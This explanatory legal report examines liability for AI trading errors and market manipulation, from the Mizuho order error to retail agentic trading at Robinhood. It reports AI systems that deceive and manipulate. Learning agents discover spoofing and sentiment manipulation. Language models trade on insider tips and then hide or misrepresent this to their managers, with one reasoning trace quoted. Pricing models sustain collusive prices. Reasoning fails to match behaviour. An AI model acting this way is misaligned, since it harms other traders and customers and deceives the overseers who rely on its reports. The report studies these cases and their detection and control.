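| 9:29:21 | Mizuho first tries to cancel; 1,822 shares already sold |
| 9:31:29 | 14,696 shares sold, more than exist |
| 9:33:25 | 43,535 shares sold, three times as many as exist |
| 9:35:43 | Mizuho begins buying shares to offset the order |
| 9:37:17 | Mizuho finishes buying |
| 9:37:25 | The exchange phones Mizuho to announce a halt |

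Exchange staff had spotted the order by 9:28 and phoned Mizuho within two minutes. But they expected Mizuho to cancel it, and some worried that halting trading would deprive other traders of opportunities. When Mizuho said at 9:35 that it could not cancel the order, they replied that in principle members had to cancel their own mistaken orders. Mizuho lost almost 40 billion yen and sued the exchange for 41.5 billion.

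The High Court found that the exchange had broken its contractual duty to provide a system that could process cancellations. Under the exchange's rules, however, Mizuho also had to prove gross negligence, which the court defined as a serious lack of care where the harm was easy to foresee and avoid.

The bug did not meet that standard. The system had run for more than five years without trouble, the failure had several causes, and the two sides disagreed about whether anyone could have found the bug beforehand. The court treated the conduct of Fujitsu, which had developed the system, as the exchange's own, so the exchange could not shift the blame to Fujitsu. But the exchange did not owe damages for ordinary carelessness in the software.

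The failure to halt trading did meet the standard. The court held that the exchange had a duty to use its power to halt trading to protect investors and the public. By 9:33:30 its staff could easily have seen that something was badly wrong, because buyers had bought far more shares than anyone could deliver. Allowing time for a decision and a minute to carry it out, the court concluded that trading should have stopped by 9:35.

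The court then reduced the damages by 30 per cent because Mizuho was partly at fault. Mizuho had made the typing error, had set no limit on the number of shares in an order, and had not required a second person to check an order after a warning. The Tokyo Stock Exchange had to pay 10.7 billion yen plus interest, or about $107 million before interest, according to The Peninsula's *Japan court fines Tokyo bourse over $400m bank blunder* (2013).

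This division is easy to misread. The Japan Times (2009) reported that the trial court, which awarded about the same sum, considered the exchange more to blame. But 70 per cent of the whole loss would have been nearly 28 billion yen. The exchange was at fault only from 9:35, so it shared only the later part of the loss:

10.7 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 15.3 billion yen

Mizuho bore the rest, or nearly three-quarters of the total.

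The 9:35 deadline is the weakest part of the judgment, and moving it by even a minute could have changed the award considerably. Sumida thought the court had not justified the deadline clearly, and she quotes another scholar who called the reasoning too abstract and arbitrary. But the basic distinction is sensible, because nobody at the exchange knew about the bug, while several people watched the impossible order trade for minutes and could have stopped it.

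The Tokyo Stock Exchange paid Mizuho Securities 13.2 billion yen, including interest, after losing at trial in 2009, according to Mondo Visione's *Notice Regarding Judgment in Litigation Against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2013). The case ended in September 2015, when Japan's Supreme Court rejected appeals from both sides. Mizuho reported a final gain of 12.8 billion yen in *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc. (“TSE”)* (2015). The difference is probably because the High Court lowered the interest rate on most of the award from 6 to 5 per cent.

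Long before then, Japan's financial regulator had ordered both firms to improve their operations, and a new rule on mistaken trades had followed in January 2006. The exchange can now suspend order matching if its system malfunctions, without waiting for the member to confirm a mistake.

### A dispute over an AI-run account

In Singapore and Tokyo, the price was obviously wrong. An investor whose AI system simply makes bad trades has a harder case, because losing money is an ordinary risk of investing.

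Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed in 2017 to run an account for a company called VWM. A system known as K1 was supposed to read news and social media, predict the mood of the markets and generate trading signals. VWM wanted no human intervention, to keep emotion and bias out of the decisions. Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) reports that the account grew to $2.5 billion, with $250 million in cash from Li, the investor behind VWM, and the rest borrowed from Citigroup.

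Trading began in late 2017. The account soon lost about $22 million, including $20 million on 14 February 2018. This loss was less than 1 per cent of the account but almost 9 per cent of Li's own money. VWM told Tyndaris to stop trading.

Tyndaris then sued VWM in England for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied this and said it had never guaranteed a profit.

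The loss on 14 February came from a stop-loss order. Li's lawyers argued that a system as sophisticated as Tyndaris had described would not have triggered it. According to Simmons & Simmons' account of the case, K1 was supposed to set the stop-losses itself. But Mattes, interviewed in Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*, said K1 was designed only to produce signals about market sentiment. If he was right, the dispute was largely about how people had described and used the system, and VWM would not have needed to prove that the AI had made a bad decision.

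The court would also have had to consider how thoroughly Tyndaris had tested K1 and how much human intervention was appropriate. Simmons & Simmons thought a defendant might someday argue that an AI system's independent decision broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the loss, but doubted that this would persuade a court in the short term. The argument would be especially weak for a manager who had promoted the lack of human intervention as an advantage.

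The parties settled in May 2020, shortly before the trial, so no court ruled on these questions, as the law firm Collyer Bristow noted. A judgment might not have resolved much for other investors, since Simmons & Simmons had expected the result to depend mainly on the contract and on what had happened before VWM signed it.

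## Who is guilty if an AI agent manipulates a market and nobody told it to?

VWM complained that an AI system had lost its money, but an AI agent could also make money by cheating, even if nobody asked it to. A jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing because he had commissioned a program that withdrew its large orders before they could trade. If an AI agent learns the same tactic without being told to, prosecutors have no such request to show a jury.

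Researchers have seen learning programs manipulate simulated markets without being told to, though most of these programs were much simpler than today's language models. US rules on manipulation might leave nobody liable, at least until somebody noticed what the program was doing.

### Learning to spoof

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually comes to favour those that earn the highest rewards. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, put such a program in a simulated stock market and rewarded it only for profit, minus a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange. The market had about a thousand other simulated traders, including ten fast traders that were vulnerable to spoofing because they predicted price movements from the balance of buy and sell orders.

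The program could buy at the market price, sell, place a buy order slightly below the market price, cancel its orders, move them to follow the price, or do nothing. It trained for ten simulated days, and Byrd measured its results over ten more. He also wrote a program designed to spoof and used its orders to train a detector. The detector scored sequences of 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing).

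| Program | Average daily profit | Average spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Written to trade honestly | $517 | 0.000 |
| Written to spoof | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learning, with no way to place waiting orders or cancel them | $405 | 0.000 |
| Learning, with every action available | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Learning, with the detector discouraging spoofing | $19,987 to $21,871 | 0.043 to 0.072 |

Byrd concluded that the program with every action available had discovered spoofing by itself and profited mostly at the expense of the fast traders. At other order sizes he tested, it made between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day.

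However, Byrd set the size of the program's waiting orders and gave it every action a spoofer needs, so it only had to find the right sequence. A real developer might supply the same actions for honest reasons, since ordinary market makers also place, move and cancel orders. But a person still chooses which actions the program can take, and an investigator could ask the reasons for that choice.

In one version with the detector, Byrd reduced the reward for a profitable sale in proportion to the spoofing score. If a sale made $1,000 and the detector scored the preceding actions at 0.9, the program got credit for only $100. The versions with the detector earned about a third as much as the one that spoofed, but about forty times as much as the honest programs. So developers have a practical way to discourage spoofing, as long as the detector recognises the kind involved.

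*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) connected a learning trader to a language model that wrote social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the trader chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive. The language model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, wrote a post about the share in that mood. A second trader read the posts and bought or sold according to their tone. The learning trader's only instruction was to maximise its reward, and it had no information about what its choices meant.

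Once the learning trader could post, its average profit rose by 50 per cent, from about $533 to $803 a day. Byrd took this as evidence that it had learned to influence the second trader for its own benefit, but the figures are less conclusive. The second trader's average loss grew by only about $2 a day, so hardly any of the extra $270 came directly from the trader the posts misled. Profits also varied so much between trials that luck may explain part of the gain. A person might also have learned to distrust the posts, which the second trader could not do.

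### Language models under test

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip and then hid this from its fictional manager, though the prompt had not told it to lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the model was continuing a story the researchers had supplied, and that changing the instructions greatly changed how often it made the trade. On this view, the experiment does not show that the aim to deceive originated in the model.

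This objection matters less to other traders, who would be just as badly off either way. But it suggests that the responsible person may be the operator, who writes the agent's prompt and decides how much pressure to put in it.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this scenario on seven models. It compared a single agent with a team of three that divided up gathering information, recommending a strategy and deciding. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4 per cent of runs and teams in 68.2 per cent. In about nine-tenths of the runs where agents traded on the tip, the agent's report concealed or misrepresented its role. The averages include runs in which the prompt demanded ruthlessness, but when the scenario threatened the organisation's survival, the agents often made the trade even under ethical instructions.

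All seven were open models, such as Llama 3.1, that are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models behaved much better in a test that involved no tip and no threat. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ordinary jobs in a simulated market, either buying a fixed quantity cheaply or continuously offering to buy and sell. Across 1,680 twelve-minute sessions, the study's surveillance rules detected no spoofing patterns. Sonnet also refused all 240 separate requests to devise a spoofing strategy.

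The surveillance rules did catch the models trading with themselves, when a new order matched one the same model had placed earlier. Without controls, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. Traders who do this deliberately to fake activity break the law, but here it looks accidental.

These results are encouraging but limited. Nobody told the models to maximise profit by any available means, and they made only about a dozen decisions per session. Byrd's program, by contrast, practised for ten days and was rewarded for whatever worked. Training an agent on its trading profits may therefore be more dangerous than asking a well-behaved model to trade.

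### High prices without an agreement

Learning programs can also harm a market by failing to compete. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated several traders who each had private information about what an asset was worth. If they all trade heavily on that information, they move the price and use up most of the profit. They earn more in total if they all hold back, but each could then earn more by trading more than the others.

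The researchers let reinforcement learning programs play the traders. The programs learned to hold back and earned more than competition would allow, "without agreement, communication, or intent". This happened in two ways:

- Where prices were informative, a large price movement showed that someone had probably traded heavily. The programs then all traded heavily for a while, which in effect punished whoever had started it.
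- Where prices were noisy, programs that had bad luck with heavy trading stopped trying it, and so never learned that it could pay.

Dou and colleagues call the first "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) adds that autonomous algorithms in such simulations manipulate prices for profit.

Language models can keep prices high too. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, had models set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds and scored the results as follows:

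(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means the firms earned what they would under competition, and 1 means they earned as much as a monopolist. With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. With three firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell to 0.36 and GPT-5's to 0.27. Most of the smaller open models competed so hard that they scored below zero.

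How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could sustain high prices when they set a new price every round and saw the full history, including their rival's prices. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and revised their plans less often, moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are also harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than another, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting now.

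Antitrust enforcement looks for communication or other evidence of a shared plan, so Dou and colleagues think current law largely fails to address this behaviour. The columnist Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", asking "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" Bichler and colleagues avoid the word for a similar reason. Brown is right about its ordinary meaning, but customers pay the higher price either way. Blame is harder to assign here than for spoofing, because each program may do nothing unlawful on its own.

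### One agent under four rules

Suppose a developer supplies an AI agent to a trading firm. An employee of the firm, the operator, tells the agent to maximise profit from E-mini futures, within a limit on how many contracts it may hold. The agent adjusts its strategy according to its results, and after some weeks it settles on a routine. It holds ten contracts, places orders to buy 400 more, waits for the price to rise by one tick, sells the ten and cancels the buy orders. One tick on ten contracts is worth $125, so 2,000 rounds make $250,000. Nobody suggested the routine, and nobody at the firm has looked at the orders.

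The US spoofing provision applies only to a person who intended to cancel the orders. The agent isn't a person, and its operator neither knew about the orders nor planned to cancel them. Recklessness is not enough, so, as Byrd noted, a learning program's inadvertent spoofing may not be a violation. A firm is normally liable for a wrong committed by an employee, but here no employee has committed one. The developer cannot have aided and abetted an offence, because nobody committed one.

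The case would change if investigators found that someone at the firm had seen the agent spoof during testing or had adjusted its reward to encourage spoofing. Messages about how the firm trained and tested the agent could therefore matter more than the exchange's records.

CFTC Rule 180.1 covers more because it bars people from using a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud either intentionally or recklessly. The CFTC could argue that it was reckless to let a profit-seeking agent place and cancel orders without anyone watching, but ordinary carelessness would not be enough. An operator might well count as reckless if its own simulations had produced spoofing and it then ran the agent unmonitored, but probably not if it had tested the agent properly, found nothing and checked its orders from time to time.

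The developer might also be reckless if it knew that the agent tended to spoof and didn't warn buyers. But the CFTC would have to persuade a court that selling an agent counts as using a manipulative device.

Rule 180.2 prohibits manipulating a price or attempting to. To prove manipulation, the CFTC has traditionally had to show that the accused could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the accused caused the artificial price, and that the accused specifically intended to cause it. The trading records might establish the first three, but the case against an operator who knew nothing would fail on intent.

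Lawyers at Husch Blackwell pointed out on LexBlog in July 2026 that both rules presuppose a person capable of the required state of mind. When an autonomous agent makes the decisions, they wrote, it is unclear "who, if anyone, holds that mental state".

In December 2024, CFTC staff issued Staff Letter 24-17 on the use of AI. It reminded firms registered with the CFTC that existing requirements apply to AI, but did not explain how a rule that depends on intent applies to a system that makes its own decisions. The Husch Blackwell lawyers expected the uncertainty to last until the CFTC issued further guidance or brought enforcement cases, and they cited no case that had resolved it.

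Under EU law, liability depends more on the effect of the orders. The Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, treats placing an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. This form of manipulation does not require intent, and the regulation expressly covers algorithmic trading. Orders are exempt if they have a legitimate reason and follow a market practice the regulator has accepted. If the agent had traded on an EU exchange, the firm would struggle to show that this exception covered 2,000 rounds of orders that almost never traded.

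The operator and the developer would be at less risk of liability. The regulation can apply to individuals who take part in a firm's decision to trade, but the operator could reply that they had decided only to use the agent. The developer would not have placed any orders. A criminal conviction under EU law generally requires intentional manipulation, so the firm might pay a large fine without anyone being guilty of a crime.

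Under the regulation, misleading statements, unlike misleading orders, count as manipulation only if the person who spread them knew, or ought to have known, that they were false or misleading. This test would be awkward to apply to the operator of an agent like Byrd's, which could post whatever sentiment was most profitable.

Judging trading by its effects does not completely avoid the question of intent. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, and other traders still draw conclusions from those orders. The obvious reason not to call the orders misleading is that the market maker was willing to trade, which is a claim about intent.

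### After a warning

Suppose the exchange now phones the firm and describes the pattern. The operator looks at the records, sees the $250,000 profit and lets the agent carry on.

| Rule | State of mind required | Before the warning | After the operator ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing provision | Intent to cancel | Probably nobody is liable | The operator may be, and the firm with them |
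| Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | The operator, only if extremely careless | The operator and the firm probably are |
| Rule 180.2 | Intent to create an artificial price | Probably nobody is liable | Depends on what the operator wanted |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, for orders | None | The firm probably is | The firm, with a stronger case against the operator |

Rule 180.1 is the easiest American rule to apply here, because continuing after such a warning is at least reckless. The spoofing provision is less certain to apply. The operator now knows that the agent will place large orders and cancel them, much as Coscia knew what his programs would do. But Coscia wanted the false orders, while the operator could claim to want only the profit and not to care how the agent made it.

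A jury would probably not find that distinction persuasive, since the profit depends on the false orders. But the law does not always treat knowing that something will happen as intending it, and the courts have not decided whether such knowledge is enough when an AI agent does the spoofing.

If the operator is guilty, the firm is liable too, because it answers for its employee. A developer that also heard about the pattern and kept maintaining the agent could be guilty of aiding and abetting, because there is now an offence to aid.

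The case is harder if the operator responds to the warning by adding "do not manipulate the market" to the prompt. Nandi and colleagues tested a similar one-sentence reminder about conduct, and it cut the number of sessions in which Sonnet traded with itself from 10 in 30 to 2. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, so adding it had no detectable benefit, and it reduced the amount of trading Haiku completed. A control that blocked such orders before they reached the market eliminated self-trading for both models.

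Adding a sentence to the prompt may help, but an operator who does not check whether it worked has little defence if the pattern continues. It is safer to stop the agent, correct it and compare its orders before and after. Byrd's results suggest that the correction would sacrifice some profit, but the operator cannot fairly count lost spoofing profits as a cost of preventing spoofing.

Because a warning matters so much, firms have a reason to avoid receiving one. An operator who never examines the agent's orders may be safer under US rules than one who examines them and hesitates. Courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but prosecutors would have to prove it was deliberate.

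### An objective standard

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should judge them by objective standards. It could presume that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require the people who design and use the program to take reasonable care. In their view, a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human with software.

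A human trader who placed an order for 400 contracts and cancelled it just after selling ten, and did this 2,000 times, would find it very hard to deny intending to cancel. Under the presumption, a court would draw the same conclusion about the agent and hold the firm responsible. The court would not have to decide whether the agent really wanted anything, the question that divides researchers over the GPT-4 experiment.

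The main objection to a rule based on foreseeable consequences is that requiring intent protects honest traders. Most cancelled orders are lawful, and such a rule could catch a market maker whose agent withdraws quotes whenever prices move. A court could reduce this risk by requiring the kind of trading record that helped to convict Coscia. The presumption would then be a sound basis for a civil penalty against the firm but a poor one for imprisoning the operator, because it concerns the agent's behaviour and not what the operator knew.

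### Strict liability and failure to prevent

Legislators could instead make the operator, or the firm employing them, liable for any manipulation by an agent, however careful they had been. This has some appeal because the firm takes the profit and can switch the agent off. It would also stop firms from avoiding liability by not checking what their agents do. But careful and careless firms would face the same liability, and a firm might pay heavily for manipulation caused by a change the developer made to the model.

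A milder version would make the firm surrender whatever it gained from the manipulation, without proof of fault, and keep penalties for those who were careless or worse. In the example, the firm would lose the $250,000 even if nobody was guilty. This would remove much of the temptation to let a profitable agent run unwatched.

Another approach is to punish the firm for failing to prevent the manipulation, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent it. Since September 2025, UK prosecutors have been able to charge large organisations this way over fraud by their employees and other associates. That offence requires a person or company to have committed the underlying fraud, so a version for AI agents would have to cover what the software did.

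*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of control that such procedures might include: monitors attached to each model, systems that combine information across a firm, regulators' software that looks for patterns across firms, and independent audits. The firm-wide systems matter for spoofing because two agents at the same firm could together produce a pattern that neither produces alone.

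The weakness of this approach is that firms may buy the recommended software and then ignore what it finds. Detectors also recognise only what resembles their training examples, so a firm with every recommended control could still miss a new form of manipulation. It would then go unpunished, which is reasonable if nobody could have done better. But the harmed traders would still have lost their money, so it makes sense to require firms both to prevent manipulation and to give up any gains from it.

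### Can an agent's written reasoning prove intent?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to provide the missing evidence. In one run by Onyame and colleagues, a manager asked Llama 3.1 whether it had known about a merger in advance. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it had used inside information and added, "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response." It then told the manager that its algorithms had identified the opportunity. A similar note from a human trader would be valuable evidence for prosecutors.

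But the reasoning may be a poor guide to what produced the behaviour. Lee and Park compared pricing models' written reasoning with their behaviour. In one run with three firms, Sonnet 4.5's reasoning referred to every rival, but the price records showed only one firm clearly responding to another. GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour much better, but it still kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park concluded that reading a model's reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard by itself and that regulators need to examine the prices.

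This objection applies more strongly to using a model's reasoning to detect misconduct than to using it as evidence in court. Once investigators suspect misconduct from the trading records, a written plan to mislead other traders is useful evidence, even if it may be incomplete. A harmless explanation is weaker evidence, because a model can give one for a harmful act.

An agent may also leave no written reasoning for a court to read. Byrd's spoofing program learned from numbers and produced none. Nandi and colleagues switched off reasoning in both Claude models, which could still trade. If courts came to rely on written reasoning, some firms would prefer agents that produced none. Regulators would therefore have to require firms to record it where the model can provide it.

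Even a clear record shows only how the agent arrived at its orders, not what the operator wanted. The record is much more damaging to the operator if they read it, because an agent's stated plan to place false orders is as good a warning as a phone call from the exchange.

Investigators could also run experiments on the agent. Lee and Park suggest testing pricing agents with hypothetical moves by competitors, to see whether their stated reasons still hold. For spoofing, an investigator could rerun the agent in a simulated market and have another trader start to fill its large order. If the order was genuine, the agent should usually keep the rest of it open. If the agent repeatedly cancels as soon as the order starts to fill, it is behaving like Coscia's program. The agent might act differently if it recognises the test, and the experiment is possible only if the firm has kept the version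 of the agent that placed the orders.

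## Who is responsible when a customer's own AI agent trades?

A trading firm that runs an AI agent has compliance staff, surveillance software and a regulator that can inspect both. In 2026 brokers began letting ordinary customers connect AI agents to their accounts. A customer who does this is the agent's operator, but may know little about trading rules or how the agent works.

### From chatbot to brokerage account

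Public, a US online broker, began introducing trading agents on 31 March, according to *Is agentic trading safe?* (Finder, 2026). Coinbase and SoFi followed in June. Robinhood, a broker with about 27.7 million customers, has the best-documented service. It announced the service on 27 May (Robinhood, 2026), although the trade press article *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) dates the launch to July.

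The customer chooses an outside agent, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, and gives it a link to Robinhood's server. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a language model operate other software. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests instructions for the agent. One is to buy $100 of a share whenever it falls 2 per cent or more in a day, which any conventional trading algorithm could do. Another is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry, which leaves the choice of shares to the agent.

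A Robinhood customer's agent can trade only in a separate account, with money the customer has put there. However, it can read the balances, holdings, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Once that data leaves Robinhood, the AI company's terms govern it.

The customer can tell the agent to get approval before each order or let it trade without asking. According to Finder's guide to the service, Robinhood was still introducing a formal approval control for outside agents, and some customers did not have it yet. Those customers presumably had to rely on the agent to follow an instruction to ask.

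Robinhood sends a phone notification after every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. This single-account kill switch works only if the customer is watching, and Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

In September, Robinhood added agents to its own app, which need no outside service. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Approvals are on by default for these agents.

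Customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, though some seemed to use them mainly for research, according to The Information. By 29 September, Robinhood (2026) counted over 150,000 customers with such accounts. Finder, citing the same company event, reports about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trading. Either customer count is under 1 per cent of Robinhood's total. By late October the accounts held over $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. That is roughly $1,250 to $1,700 per customer, so most seem to be experimenting with small sums.

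### "Solely responsible"

Robinhood told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and for whatever the agents do. Under its terms, the customer assumes all the risk, and Robinhood "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The US scheme that protects brokerage accounts replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets when a broker fails, but does not cover a bad trade.

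The brokers have a good case. The customer chooses the agent, writes its instructions, decides how much money to give it and keeps any profit. If brokers had to refund an agent's mistakes, customers could keep the winning trades and dispute the losing ones. Sophie Gerber, who runs an Australian company that helps firms report their trades to regulators, told Adoni that people who give an agent permission are responsible "as though you did it yourself".

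Robinhood's claim that it has no control over AI agents is harder to accept for the agents inside its own app. Finder reports that Robinhood makes the same disclaimer about them, yet Robinhood decides which models to offer, designs the screen and sets the defaults.

A contract can usually settle whether the customer or the broker bears a loss. Gerber thought it very unlikely, even under current terms, that a customer could have an agent's trades declared invalid. Robinhood disclaims losses from the agent's decisions, but that disclaimer should not cover Robinhood's own mistakes. If an agent orders ten shares and a fault at Robinhood turns the order into a hundred, the disclaimer should not cover losses on the other ninety, because the agent did not decide to buy them.

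Section 29(a) of the US Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the rules under it. If those rules require Robinhood to check an order, it must do so even if the customer has agreed to assume all risk.

The law firm Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, thought Robinhood's wording suggested that the customer is responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the AI. Even if the wording means that, accepting it does not make a customer guilty of spoofing. Nor does it stop regulators from charging the broker, since they are not party to the contract.

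### The $250,000 tip

On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X, but sent everything it had. An OpenAI employee had built the bot a few days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money*.

Finder reports a loss of about $250,000, a figure that came from the bot itself. The balance had apparently grown fivefold within days and might have sold for much less, so the figure may be too high.

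No brokerage account was involved, and the employee was both the bot's developer and its operator, so blame does not have to be divided between those two roles. The employee let the bot send its whole balance and relied on a sentence in the prompt to prevent errors. A limit on each transfer, or a separate wallet holding $500 for tips, would have kept the loss small even if the bot had misunderstood everything it read.

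The stranger might still have to give the money back, because the law in many countries lets people recover payments they made by mistake. The stranger could reply that the payment was a gift and that the owner had authorised the bot to make gifts. Lord Mance's approach in the Quoine case would help the owner, since a reasonable person who expected a small tip and received $250,000 would realise that something had gone wrong. The outcome would be less certain under a test based only on what the owner had been thinking, because the owner probably never considered this kind of mistake.

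Suppose the same thing happens at a broker. A customer tells an agent to buy $100 of a stock, but it spends the whole $1,600 in its account. The stock then halves in value. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the $800 loss. The separate account has protected the rest of the customer's savings, and a working approval step would have shown the wrong amount before the purchase.

To dispute the loss, the customer would have to show what happened. Robinhood promises that its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, but it is not obvious how they would see an instruction typed into another company's chatbot. The lawyer Christiana Aristidou told Adoni that in litigation the decisive issue may initially be "whether anyone can reconstruct what happened". She said a defensible system would need to keep, among other things, the customer's original instructions,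 the data the agent received, the broker's controls and warnings, and the version of the agent that acted. The customer, the broker and the developer may each hold some of this information.

### Do the broker's duties cover an agent's orders?

The market access rule, which the SEC enforced against Knight Capital, makes no exception for orders from AI agents. If Robinhood sends an agent's order directly to a stock exchange, it must apply the rule's controls. Brokers often pass small investors' orders to a market maker instead. If the market maker sends the order on to an exchange, the market maker must apply the controls. If it fills the order from its own shares, the rule may not apply. This reading is based on the rule's wording, and a regulator or court might refine it.

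The rule applies to orders, so Robinhood's statement that it does not supervise the agents makes no difference here. Wedbush paid a penalty after it relied on platforms it did not run to control its customers' orders. A broker that let an agent's developer set the limits on the agent's orders would be making the same mistake.

The rule would do little for the customer in the $1,600 example. It exists to protect the market and the broker's finances, and a $1,600 purchase from an account with $1,600 in it threatens neither. The rule also covers only securities, so it would not apply to most of the cryptocurrency trades that Robinhood's agents can now make.

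A broker should also watch for manipulation. Adoni asked what would happen if an agent produced a manipulative pattern without anyone telling it to, and Aristidou answered that "The AI did it" is not a defence to inadequate surveillance. The broker has a record of every order the agent placed and cancelled, which the customer may never look at. The broker will often be the first to notice manipulation, or the first to hear about it from an exchange. A broker that keeps sending the orders after such a warning would have trouble arguing that only the customer was responsible for the agent.

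### Could the developer be an investment adviser?

Under US law, an investment adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. A broker is someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others. Both generally have to register with the SEC and follow its rules. The Husch Blackwell lawyers thought it was unsettled whether an autonomous agent gives investment advice in this sense. If it does, the adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or a firm that licenses it to customers.

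A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can reasonably argue that it is not an adviser, because it charges the same subscription whether people ask about shares or recipes. It could also cite *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register because the newsletter gave every reader the same impersonal advice. The argument gets weaker once the agent can read a customer's holdings and choose shares to suit them, and it would be weaker still if the company marketed the agent specifically for picking investments.

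Whether the developer could be a broker depends more on who carries out the trade. An outside agent sends a request, and Robinhood, a registered broker, carries it out. The lawyers found the issue especially difficult when a firm offers software and also creates "the pathway" through which the software can place orders.

Under an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest, a broker such as Robinhood must act in an ordinary customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. If an agent in Robinhood's app suggests a share, the SEC could treat the suggestion as Robinhood's recommendation. Robinhood describes the accounts as self-directed and the decisions as the customer's.

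The distinction matters because Robinhood also owns a registered investment adviser that manages portfolios for customers. Someone who moved money from that service to an agent in the app would lose the protection of an adviser's legal duties if the agent counted as their own tool. They might notice little difference, since software would be choosing the investments in both cases. Aristidou was particularly concerned about agents that favour products on which the platform earns more.

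Husch Blackwell expected the SEC to answer such questions case by case, through enforcement actions that could take years to litigate, much as it had with cryptocurrency. A better approach would start with who selected the agent and who tailored it to the customer. Under that test, customers are responsible for the choices of an outside chatbot they connected themselves, and Robinhood should owe the duties of a broker or adviser when its own app supplies the agent.

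### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives raised many of these issues in a letter to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They complained that the brokers' disclaimers left it unclear who was legally responsible. They also noted that AI companies had so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework", though their systems were making or enabling important investment decisions.

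Several of the thirteen questions concern who is responsible:

- What duties and liability do AI developers have when their agents trade for small investors?
- Does using an outside agent reduce any of the broker's obligations?
- When would an agent or its developer have to register as a broker or an investment adviser?
- Has the SEC required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits, approval steps or records of transactions?

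The members also asked whether the SEC had given any broker formal approval before launch, whether it had studied the risk of agents acting on false information or hidden instructions, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software.

They asked for written answers by 31 July. Finder's guide, which covers events up to September, mentions the deadline but no reply, and describes the regulatory framework as "still being written".

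European authorities had not settled the matter either. Adoni noted that the EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, and that a major review published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in July discussed AI agents without directly mentioning agentic trading. Nauman Anees, who runs the broker ThinkMarkets, exaggerated when he told Adoni that "there is no AI governance or rules", because a broker's existing duties still apply when a customer connects an agent. But there is no official account of how they apply.

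### Too fast for a person to approve

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal in June that it was unrealistic to expect a person to review, approve or change each action at the speed of agentic trading, Adoni reported. Regulators were instead considering kill switches and circuit breakers, which markets already use for conventional algorithms.

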